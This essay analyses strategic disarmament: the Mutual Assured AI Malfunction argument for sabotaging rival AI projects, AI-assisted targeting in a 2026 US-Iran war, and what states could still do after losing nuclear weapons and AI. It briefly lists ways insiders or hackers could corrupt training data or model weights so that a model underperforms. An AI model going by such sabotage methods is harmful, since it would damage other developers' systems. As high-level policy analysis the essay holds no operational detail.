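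Data centre owners have begun to adapt. The UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Security analysts told the outlet that nets and jammers to stop drones cost much less than air-defence batteries and underground halls. Oracle is reluctant to reveal where its new Gulf data centres are, one of its executives said in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Air defence for data centres may remain scarce because refineries and desalination plants usually take priority, as James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes points out in Desmarais (2026), *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war*.

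### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Iran attacked data centres after a war had started, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that major powers would sabotage each other's AI even in peacetime to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. The rival could use the superintelligence to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Each state can therefore expect others to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, which should deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading powers are already in this situation.

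The attacks they describe become steadily more severe:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building, where and with whom.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage training data, model weights or chips, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The attacker threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI.

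Hendrycks and colleagues think the fourth step would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to disrupt quietly. At most AI companies, a spy would need only one unknown flaw in Slack, the office messaging service, or in the iPhone. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck.

Pimpale describes a case that makes this plausible. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, apparently sabotaged his colleagues' training runs for months to get more computing power for his own project. According to unconfirmed reports, he altered their shared software, stopped large experiments, and attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault. If one intern could do this, an intelligence service could probably do more. But Pimpale notes that poor security made many of the intern's actions possible, and a laboratory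 that expects foreign saboteurs would be harder to fool.

Pimpale estimates that several kinds of cyberattack together might delay a leading country's AI by several months, which could cancel most of the seven-month lead he thinks the United States has over China. Stricter security in response would slow the leader further. But if the leader discovers the sabotage, it may also find the attacker's spies who were stealing its secrets. Pimpale therefore expects a trailing country to spend most of its time stealing and to save sabotage for when delay is urgent.

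Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A huge underground data centre would also be hard to cool and enlarge. Rivals could sabotage the project during the years of construction, and insiders could still damage it afterwards.

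### Would sabotage stop a determined leader?

Delaney separates the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives his own odds for each, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70 per cent. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down:

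0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much depends on the last claim. The same figures give a 42 per cent chance that attacks cause a six-month delay, whether or not the United States then backs down. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot hope to compete.

Unclear red lines are one reason to doubt that threats of sabotage would deter a rival. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a country that adds some chips every month may never do anything that obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that states should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. Delaney adds that vague threats can deter too. NATO has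 not said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if it knew nobody would fire. Small acts of sabotage could also show where a red line lies before anyone uses missiles. That may work against a cautious leader, but one who thinks the threats are a bluff may not stop until the attacks are serious.

A leader could also move its AI underground or train one model across many sites, so that no single strike would stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues answer mainly that burying data centres would be expensive and slow. Delaney notes that computing power is still very centralised, and that a rival can catch up while the leader spends time on protection. A saboteur could also claim to have hidden malicious code in the leader's models, and even a false claim might make the leader hesitate to use them in weapons. Dispersal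 will protect a leader better if companies learn to train well across distant sites, and the UAE's plans suggest that owners start thinking about dispersal after an attack.

Escalation is the most serious danger. Warning systems cannot show whether an incoming ballistic or hypersonic missile carries a nuclear warhead. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, so a strike on them could look like a decapitation strike. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres in remote places and developing better cyber attacks to make missiles unnecessary. Pimpale also favours remote sites, and considers commando raids as an alternative with less nuclear risk but a high chance of capture. None of this helps with the data centres already near Washington. A state that attacked only its rival's AI would leave the rival's nuclear weapons intact.

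Attacks may also come too late. According to Pimpale, by the time a government feels threatened enough to bomb data centres, the strikes will probably make little difference. Delaney is more hopeful about timing, because he expects even a rapid improvement in AI to take months or years, long enough for China to notice. But he also says that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A government that shares this doubt would be slow to risk a war. An attack early enough to work has to be based on a forecast, because the clearest evidence of danger would be weapons that no longer depend on the data centres.

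### An illustration of recovery

Suppose an attack on a state's data centres succeeds and the state starts to rebuild. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. If its compute grows by doubling from whatever is left:

doublings needed = log₂(1 ÷ share of compute left)

A state that loses 95 per cent of its compute must double what remains about 4.3 times to return to its old level.

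| Compute destroyed | Doublings needed | If compute doubles every year | If it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 6 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 4.3 | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |

The attacker would keep growing while the victim recovered. If the two states had equal compute before the attack and both doubled it every year afterwards, the attacker would still have 20 times as much as the victim when the victim got back to its old level.

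The formula assumes that a state with less compute can buy or build less each year. That may be true if the state pays for new chips with income from the old ones, or if the attack also damaged its suppliers. But if its compute was doubling every year before the attack, its suppliers were due to deliver about as many chips over the next year as it already owned. If the suppliers survived, and the state could find buildings and power for the chips, it could recover from a 95 per cent loss in about a year. If the attacker destroyed the chip factories or cut off imports, recovery could take longer than the times in the table. To cause a long delay, an attacker would therefore also have to attack the factories or bomb each new data centre.

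The loss would affect training far more than everyday use. A training run that took three months on all of the state's chips would take five years on the remaining 5 per cent. Running an existing model takes much less computing power. If the state kept 50,000 of a million AI chips, and each copy of its best model needed eight, it could still run 6,250 copies around the clock. That would be far too few for the whole economy, but the government could reserve them for designing weapons, finding flaws in enemy software and planning how to rebuild.

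### What survives the data centres

Weapons and discoveries made with AI's help would remain usable after the AI was disabled. A missile that AI helped to design flies just as well after the data centre is gone, and engineers can make more from the same drawings. A satellite already in orbit keeps taking pictures. The guidance modules on Ukrainian drones can follow a target without a data centre. If an AI has found a flaw in an enemy's software, a person can exploit the flaw until the enemy fixes it.

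Pimpale therefore concludes that attacking AI infrastructure no longer matters once the weapons it helped produce are in place. That is slightly too strong, because some military systems depend on data centres every day. RUSI cites Ukraine's Delta, which helps commanders manage a battle, and the American Maven Smart System, both of which run on commercial clouds. Their operators could probably move them to other data centres, but would have a serious problem if the country had lost most of its computing power.

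A late attack that left the leader with only 5 per cent of its compute would also make it harder for the leader to respond to countermeasures, such as new decoys and tunnels, as quickly as Pimpale expects. The leader could still strike with what it had, and might strike sooner if it expected its advantage to fade.

### Compared with disabling nuclear weapons

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
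| Visibility | Silos are easy to find, submarines at sea are not | Large data centres are easy to find, copies of the weights are not |
| Copying | A state has to build every warhead | A state can copy a model in hours |
| Rebuilding | Needs nuclear material and specialised plants, unless warheads survive in storage | Needs chips, buildings and power, but no new research if the weights survive |
| Proof of success | The attacker can inspect destroyed silos but may not know what it missed | The attacker can see ruined buildings but not hidden copies |

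AI is easier to disable than a nuclear arsenal in one respect, which is that the attacker can miss more of its targets and still succeed. An attacker that misses 5 per cent of a large nuclear arsenal may lose several cities within hours, whereas a rival left with 5 per cent of its compute has still lost most of its ability to train new models, perhaps for years.

Keeping a rival's AI disabled is harder than disabling it. A state that has fired or lost its last warhead needs material and plants to make another, and an attacker can look for those. But a state that has lost its data centres may still have people who know how to use its best model, and a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe. Satellite images can show that a data centre has burned down, but not whether somebody copied the weights first. To find out, the attacker would need inspectors inside the country to search for a drive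 small enough to fit in a coat pocket.

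## What happened when Iran, without nuclear weapons or leading AI, was attacked in 2026?

Nobody has stripped a major power of both its nuclear weapons and its AI, so the evidence about what would follow is indirect. The nearest test is the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Iran had neither nuclear weapons nor leading AI. The United States had both, and most experts believe Israel has nuclear weapons too. The attackers killed Iran's ruler on the first day and then struck thousands of targets. More than nine months later, his son was in power and Iran was still fighting over the sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

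### From February to December 2026

The attack began on 28 February, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump called for regime change. Iran fired back at Israel within hours. It also launched missiles or drones at all six Gulf Arab countries that day, according to Ewers and Tabatabai in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, almost stopped. On 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

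A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks failed and the United States began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April. Iran declared the strait open on 17 April and closed it again the next day, as The American Conservative's *Ceasefire Day 11* reports. On 17 June the two governments signed an interim agreement, and the United States lifted its blockade the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026). The two countries were exchanging strikes again within ten days. The Indian Express' *US and Iran ‘stand down’ on strikes* (2026) describes a second truce on 28 June, which collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. By 19 July Iranian authorities had counted American attacks on 95 locations in ten days.

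The war had not ended by early December. On 4 December Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States was again blockading Iran and had redirected 163 ships. Trump argued that the blockade was working so well that he needed neither new strikes nor a deal.

### How AI turned intelligence into target lists

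American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It began in 2017 as a tool for sorting drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. An officer can pick a target on the screen, and Maven suggests which unit should attack it, by what route and with what weapon. After the strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

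Sources disagree about how much Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. Klare says commanders could use Claude with Maven to list targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an interface that helped people use Maven's other models, and says Claude did not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be right if Claude interpreted an officer's request and other parts of Maven found the targets.

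Maven speeds up a process that already existed. Defense One sets out the steps, drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and a separate list of places such as schools that nobody may strike.
3. A weapons specialist matches the targets with the available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike.
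5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will attack.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. The research centre CSET reports that 20 people in an American army corps had earlier used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

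American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, over 5,500 by 11 March and over 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It is unclear how much AI contributed to this pace. The claim that AI made the first day's total possible comes from the *Washington Post*, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In a report reprinted in Jewish World Review's *war games*, Cooper described the opening attack as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, which would mean the United States managed about half as much long before Maven existed. The number of aircraft and missiles also limits the pace, so AI probably removed one bottleneck among several.

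### Who checked the targets?

Cooper promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. A spokesman for his command said AI screened the data first, freeing people to verify the results. But human approval protects civilians only if the reviewer has enough time and the right information. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says reviewers had very little time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "mistakes will be made". Even if reviewers had let through only one wrong target in every thousand, 13,000 strikes would have hit 13 wrong places.

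The worst documented mistake happened on the first day, when two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. By 2017 satellite images showed walls separating it from the base, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as a military site in 2026.

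In March, officials told the *New York Times* that human error, not new technology, had probably caused the Minab school strike. Bloomberg later described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation, which the Pentagon had not published by late November. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's account, some staff had relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time for checking. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that the Pentagon had cut the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths, and that nobody from them reviewed the site.

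Palantir denies responsibility for errors in the underlying data, and there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. On this account, the target came from an old mistake rather than from AI. AI let staff process that mistake faster, and some trusted it to do a check they should have done themselves. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind each target, and these have reportedly found some anomalies. Better software could therefore prevent some errors of this kind, if somebody requests it and it receives the relevant information.

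A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The White House dismissed the findings. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) studied the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, though those early tools were much simpler. By mid-April the war had killed at least 3,000 people in Iran, 23 in Israel and 13 American service members, according to WTOP News' *The Latest* (2026).

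### What the bombing achieved

The first weeks were very successful militarily. The strikes killed Khamenei and dozens of other senior leaders. By the White House's count, the targets of the first 38 days included more than 2,000 command posts and communications sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. American forces also destroyed several warships and hit important naval bases, and a submarine sank an Iranian frigate off Sri Lanka. These figures do not show how much Iran could repair or replace.

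The fall in Iranian attacks is better evidence. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the early days of the war. On 10 March, General Dan Caine said missile attacks had fallen by 90 per cent and drone attacks by 83 per cent. Almost four weeks into the war, Just Security's *Iran Built a Military to Survive the American Way of War* put the declines at 90 and 95 per cent, respectively.

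Iran's missile attacks fell by 90 per cent in ten days and then apparently stayed near the lower level for more than two weeks, although the attackers hit thousands more targets. The fall alone does not show whether Iran was unable to launch more missiles or was holding back. Iran may have kept some mobile launchers that the Americans and Israelis could not find, or it may have been saving missiles. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran was choosing fewer and more valuable targets, and notes that there is no reliable public estimate of how many missiles it has left. In July Iran was still hitting countries that host American bases.

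### Why killing the leader did not stop the war

Iran had spent about 25 years watching American campaigns in neighbouring countries, which usually began with attacks on leaders, communications and air defences. According to Just Security, Iran responded with a "mosaic" of dispersed forces that could keep fighting if they lost contact with the capital. Its missiles and drones damaged at least eleven American bases in the first month. Iran also shot down at least a dozen American MQ-9 drones and damaged an F-35 fighter.

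The government, like the armed forces, kept functioning after its leaders were killed. A new leader took over eight days after the old one died. Ewers and Tabatabai explain that the Islamic Republic has overlapping military, clerical and civilian institutions whose purpose is to keep it in power. They add that attempts to change the regime were always likely to strengthen its more radical members, and that this seems to have happened. The attackers had killed the man who could have ordered Iran to stop fighting, and his successors had more reason to fear that they would be killed if they surrendered.

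American experts had expected Iran's allied armed groups to inflict much of the harm in a war. But in the first weeks, Hezbollah in Lebanon fought less intensely than they had predicted, and the Houthis in Yemen waited a month before firing at all. Iran had to rely on its own missiles and drones, including those that struck Amazon's data centres, and above all on its position beside the Strait of Hormuz.

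### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran lost much of its navy but could still stop most of the traffic. Neda Bolourchi, a historian writing for the Modern War Institute, collected these measurements:

| What changed | Size of the fall | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| All ships crossing, within a day of the first strikes | 81% | 22 February |
| Crude oil tankers on 1 March | From 24 to 4 | Daily average in January |
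| Tanker crossings by 12 March | About 92% | The week before the war |
| Outbound crude oil, early March | 95% | Normal trade |
| Outbound liquefied natural gas, early March | 99% | Normal trade |

Fertiliser exports almost stopped too. The strait normally carries between a fifth and a third of the global volume of each of these goods.

Iran didn't need to control the sea to disrupt tanker traffic. A shipping company will not send a tanker if the crew refuses to sail or no insurer will cover it, and a few mines, drones and missiles are enough to scare off both. The United States could win every fight with Iranian boats and still fail to persuade shipowners that the next voyage was safe. Even destroying 90 per cent of a fleet may not restore trade if the rest can still hit ships occasionally.

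The closure was also selective. Iran let its own cargoes and those of some other countries through, charged some ships a toll in Chinese currency, and kept out its enemies and the countries aligned with them. American planners had not expected this. They had assumed that Iran would close the strait only as a last resort, because it exports its own oil through it. Oil rose above $100 a barrel. It fell by 9 per cent when Iran declared the strait open in April, and dropped again when the June agreement took effect, which suggests that the closure accounted for a good part of the rise.

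Iran could not bomb American cities, but it put pressure on American voters by raising the price of petrol. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November elections.

By December Iran's hold on the strait was weaker. The American military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil. Iran claimed almost daily that tankers had hit its mines, but independent monitors could not confirm most of its claims. The United States said there were no mines, though it had destroyed two mine-laying drones within a week. The United States can evidently keep much of the oil moving, but only through a costly operation with no end date.

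### Running short of missiles

The attackers and their allies also used up weapons that take years to replace. Bolourchi writes that the United States may need three or more years to restock several important systems. Demand is greatest for Tomahawk cruise missiles, which destroy targets on land, and for Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. Ukraine, the Gulf states and American forces in the Pacific all want the same weapons.

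Iran launched 500 ballistic missiles in the early days. If defenders fired two interceptors at each, they would have used 1,000 on those missiles alone. Iran could spread its launches over months, so the defenders had to be ready every night. Cheap Shahed drones made the problem worse, because a defender who has run out of cheap interceptors must either use an expensive one or let the drone hit.

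AI made this shortage more important by removing another limit, which was how quickly targets could be found. Maven could suggest targets faster than American factories could make missiles. A similar campaign against China would face many more targets and much stronger air defences, so an attacker that had not spent years building up its stocks would probably run short sooner.

### Failure, success or unfinished work?

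Chatham House concluded in July that the campaign had failed politically. The bombing had not brought down the government, forced it to accept American terms or clearly broken its missile forces. Iran still refused to stop enriching uranium and had added control of the strait to its essential interests. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Joshi similarly criticises the strikes for lacking a "causal mechanism" linking the targets to the aims of the war.

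American leaders describe the same events as a success. Cooper said in March that his forces were on the way to eliminating Iran's ability to threaten Americans. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that Trump wrote in December that the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran" "without even using major force". Bolourchi partly agrees. She judges that Iran lost militarily inside its own borders but moved the contest to shipping, energy and politics, where the United States was weaker.

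A third view, which Trump has come close to endorsing, is that the attackers stopped too soon. In June he warned that the United States might have to finish the job militarily, and in December he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. But by July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. More bombing would have had to hit what Iran had rebuilt, or power stations and other things civilians depend on. That would have been a different strategy, which would have harmed more people and might still have failed.

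The evidence suggests that military success had not produced political success by December. One of the main things the United States obtained in the June agreement was the reopening of a strait that had been open until it attacked. That judgement could still change, because the blockade is hurting Iran. Its currency had already fallen to record lows in July, and the discontent that caused mass protests before the war remains. But if Iran eventually gives way, it will be in large part because of months of economic pressure.

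### How far the comparison goes

The United States and Israel never invaded Iran. An army that held the coast could have removed many of the launchers that threatened ships, and one that held Tehran could have installed another government. The war is therefore much weaker evidence about what conquest could do than about what bombing can do. Trump's first stated aim, regime change, was ambitious, but the means were limited, and he later concentrated on nuclear talks and reopening the strait. A state that believed its survival was at stake might accept far more deaths and spend far more money.

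The attackers were also using the AI of early 2026, which helped people choose among targets that sensors had already found but could not reveal every truck or tunnel. The systems Pimpale imagines for the 2030s would track launchers continuously, and might have ended Iran's missile attacks instead of reducing them by 90 per cent. They would have made less difference to the strait. A few hidden weapons can frighten insurers, so the attacker would have to find almost every weapon, including mines and drones small enough to hide in a garage.

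Geography helped Iran greatly. Few countries lie beside a passage on which the world economy depends so heavily, and a disarmed Russia or China would have to find other ways to hurt an attacker. But both are far stronger than Iran, which entered the war with a weak economy, an unpopular government and air defences that Israel had already attacked in 2025. Nine months of bombing did not make Iran give way, so bombing would probably be even less effective against a country many times richer.

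Russia and China also gave Iran intelligence and military aid, and China kept buying its oil, though neither country put Iran ahead of its other interests. If a state disarmed all its rivals at once, the countries it attacked would have no such backers.

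## What could a state still do after losing its nuclear weapons and its AI?

Iran kept fighting with missiles and drones, and by using its position beside a narrow strait. Without nuclear weapons or AI, Russia or China would still have much larger armed forces and industries than Iran, and might threaten things that Iran did not. Some of its remaining means could deter the attacker from going further, some would help it resist by inflicting losses at each further step, and some would only delay the attacker.

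Deterrence is difficult because the attacker has already struck. A threat can prevent only what the attacker wants next, such as inspections, a new government or an occupation. The attacker can also answer any threat with its remaining nuclear weapons.

| Means | What it can mainly do | What must exist before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Deter, unreliably | The weapons |
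| Fallout bombs at home | Deter, if enough survive | The bombs, and public knowledge of them |
| Ordinary missiles and drones | Resist | Stocks and factories |
| Sabotage by agents | Delay | Agents in place |
| Withholding minerals | Delay, and help in bargaining | The attacker's dependence on them |
| Rebuilding nuclear weapons | Deter, after a gap | Nuclear material and skilled people |
| Other states' arsenals | Deter attacks on their owners | The arsenals |

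An attacker able to find every submarine and mobile launcher could probably find and block fallout bombs too, but that ability would probably help little against mineral controls, so each of these options has to be assessed separately.

### Biological and chemical weapons

A government that cannot get a missile through its enemy's defences may look for a weapon that doesn't rely on missiles. Pimpale describes this as giving up control over whom a weapon kills in order to keep the ability to retaliate.

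The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making or keeping biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did the same for chemical ones. The United States, Russia and China have joined all three treaties, so any of them would have to openly violate its commitments to threaten another state with these weapons.

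Nazi Germany is the closest precedent for a cornered great power with such weapons. It had large stocks of poison gas in 1945 but did not use them on the battlefield, even as Allied armies overran the country. Historians usually give fear of retaliation as one of the main reasons. The gas did not deter the Allies, who kept demanding unconditional surrender. In 1991 an American-led coalition attacked Iraq even though Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq did not use them. The coalition had vaccinated many of its troops and given them protective suits, and the American government had warned of severe retaliation.

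Such weapons are also hard to control. At the Battle of Loos in 1915, some of the gas the British army released drifted back over its own trenches. A contagious disease could do far more harm, because it could spread among the user's own people and into countries that had no part in the war. Pimpale points out that those countries would bear the risk without any benefit, and might impose sanctions on a state that built such a weapon.

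A biological weapon cannot deter anyone if it is secret, as the Soviet Union's large programme was for years after it signed the 1972 treaty. If the state announces the weapon, the enemy can prepare for it, which is why Pimpale calls such weapons a "wasting asset". An accident can also kill the state's own citizens, as in 1979, when a release from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Pimpale fears similar accidents if a military rushes to build a deterrent.

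An attacker probably couldn't find every laboratory or store, since satellites can't show what people do inside a building. The attacker could still prepare its own population, and better AI might help it develop medical protection sooner. The threat of these weapons might make it hesitate before an occupation. But using them would give it a reason to destroy cities it had spared, so they are a poor replacement for a lost nuclear arsenal.

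### Fallout bombs detonated at home

A "salted" bomb is a nuclear weapon designed to maximise lasting fallout. Its owner would detonate it at home and let the wind carry the fallout to the enemy, which makes missile defences irrelevant. The idea of a weapon that needs no delivery goes back to the 1950s, when the physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb. The planned delivery method was reportedly "Backyard", because people thought the explosion would kill everyone on Earth wherever it happened, though Pimpale thinks they were probably wrong.

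He also doubts that salted bombs would end the world, because most fallout lands near the explosion, and China and the United States are far apart. Where the fallout did land, people could not simply wait indoors with stored food. Its radioactivity could have a half-life of about five years, so a quarter would remain after ten years and a sixteenth after twenty.

The enemy would also have time to prepare, because the owner has to announce the bombs to deter anyone. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn proposed grading food by contamination. Children and pregnant women would get the cleanest food, and only people aged 45 or over could buy one of the dirtier grades, since they would probably die of something else before developing cancer.

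Pimpale estimates that tens of thousands to millions of people would die in the enemy country, depending on the number of bombs and the quality of such preparations. Even the best case would disrupt life about as much as the COVID-19 pandemic. He concludes that salted bombs would probably deter even a country with much better AI, if enough of them went off.

That condition is hard to meet. The bombs would be large, fixed and publicly known, so an attacker that could destroy missile silos before launch could destroy most of these bombs too. An owner that waited for proof of an attack might lose them, but one that detonated them on warning would poison its own country if the warning were a false alarm, like the American one in 1980.

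The threat is also hard to believe, because most of the dead would be the owner's own citizens. To carry it out, a government that had lost its missiles but kept its cities would have to destroy some of what it had left. Pimpale accepts that other countries would therefore find it harder to rule out a bluff. He also expects strong opposition from people living near the bombs. China's government could probably suppress that opposition, but in the United States it might stop the project, as opposition in Nevada stopped the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain. Sanctions from other countries could also slow the owner's other military preparations.

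The attacker would not be certain of destroying every bomb. But a few bombs exploding on another continent might do it little harm, whereas a few surviving missiles could destroy several of its cities.

### Missiles, drones and saboteurs

An attack aimed only at nuclear weapons and AI would leave most of a major power's conventional missiles and drones intact, although it would destroy many bombers and submarines that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The victim could use what remained against power stations, waterworks and ports.

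Ordinary missiles cannot threaten a population in the way that nuclear missiles can. About 10 per cent of the roughly 700 ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel got past its defences, and 23 civilians died, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war* (2026). That is about one death for every three missiles that got through, in a country with good shelters and warning systems. A single nuclear warhead could kill tens of thousands of people in a city.

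They are more useful against infrastructure, because one hit can affect many people. On 17 May 2026, a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed diesel generators for backup power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported normal radiation levels and no injuries but called the strike a serious compromise of nuclear safety. The Gulf states also get most of their drinking water from coastal desalination plants, which are hard to protect and slow to replace.

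The United States and Israel have greatly reduced Iran's attacks but not ended them. In mid-November 2026, more than eight months into the war, Iran was still sending drones towards Bahrain, where defences intercepted them, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). After the shorter war of June 2025, Iran had restocked its missiles faster than either attacker expected. The Israeli analyst Yaakov Katz told the Washington Examiner that the attackers mostly hit military targets and launch sites in 2025 and attacked the factories in 2026.

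A more advanced attacker could find launchers and factories faster, but Russia and China have far more of both. Distance would protect the United States better. Russia could hit much of Europe and China could hit Japan, but neither has many non-nuclear missiles that can reach the American mainland.

Agents already living in the attacker's country avoid the problem of distance. In July 1916 German agents blew up a depot at Black Tom, in New York harbour, that was supplying munitions to Germany's enemies. The explosion did great damage, but the shipments continued, and the United States entered the war against Germany the following April. In June 1942 Germany landed eight saboteurs from submarines to attack American industry. One of them went to the FBI, which caught the others before they damaged anything.

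AI could help the attacker search payments, travel records and messages for signs of such agents. But an agent who does nothing suspicious until the war starts leaves little to find, so some would probably go undetected and could then delay troop movements or repairs. As a deterrent, they have the same weakness as hidden access to a computer network, since making the threat believable could expose them.

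### Withholding rare earths

A state can exert economic pressure without hiding anything if it sells something the attacker cannot quickly get elsewhere. China's strongest position is in rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for motors and weapons. In 2024, China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made an even larger share of the finished magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

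In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths. In October it announced much broader controls. They covered Chinese rare earths and technology in which these made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* explains. Trump threatened a 100 per cent import duty and a ban on exports of critical software.

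The two governments agreed a truce at the end of that month, and China suspended the October controls for a year. According to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule extending its own export restrictions to foreign subsidiaries half owned by blacklisted companies. The Chinese controls therefore seem to have helped win a limited concession within about three weeks. Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's most advanced chips.

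China has kept the threat available by extending the suspension, in November 2026, only until 10 January 2027. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that a separate suspension, for gallium, germanium and antimony, runs until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told the broadcaster that exporters still need licences and that China still bans exports to American military users. That ban did not stop the United States from fighting a large war in 2026, because its forces already had their weapons.

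Replacing Chinese supplies of gallium, germanium and antimony can take years. China produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. When it restricted exports in August 2023, prices jumped and buyers looked for other sources. More than two years later, new Western projects for the three minerals were still not expected to reach large-scale production within another year. On that forecast, a customer would have waited more than three years for a replacement.

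For refined rare earths, the time depends on how much the rest of the world needs and how fast it can build:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(amount needed ÷ amount produced)

If countries outside China need 30 per cent of world output and refine 9 per cent, they must increase production about 3.3 times, which would take about three and a half years if they can double it every two years. The 30 per cent and the two-year doubling time are guesses, but even a rich country would struggle to cut the wait to a few months.

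An attacker that spent years preparing a disarming strike could also stockpile metal. If it bought 25 per cent more than it used each year, it would have a full year's supply after four years, although China might notice and refuse the export licences. Once the war began, the attacker would have to seize China's refineries and keep them running, or make China resume exports, because bombing the refineries would not produce any metal. Better AI would do little to change this in the first few years, though it might speed up the search for substitutes.

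Pimpale expects natural resources to become relatively more valuable once AI makes intellectual work cheap. He lists rare earths among the concessions China could offer a stronger rival in a treaty, so they may be more useful in bargaining than as a threat to stop a war. The attacker can also apply economic pressure, since China imports most of its oil, much of it by sea.

### Rebuilding the bomb

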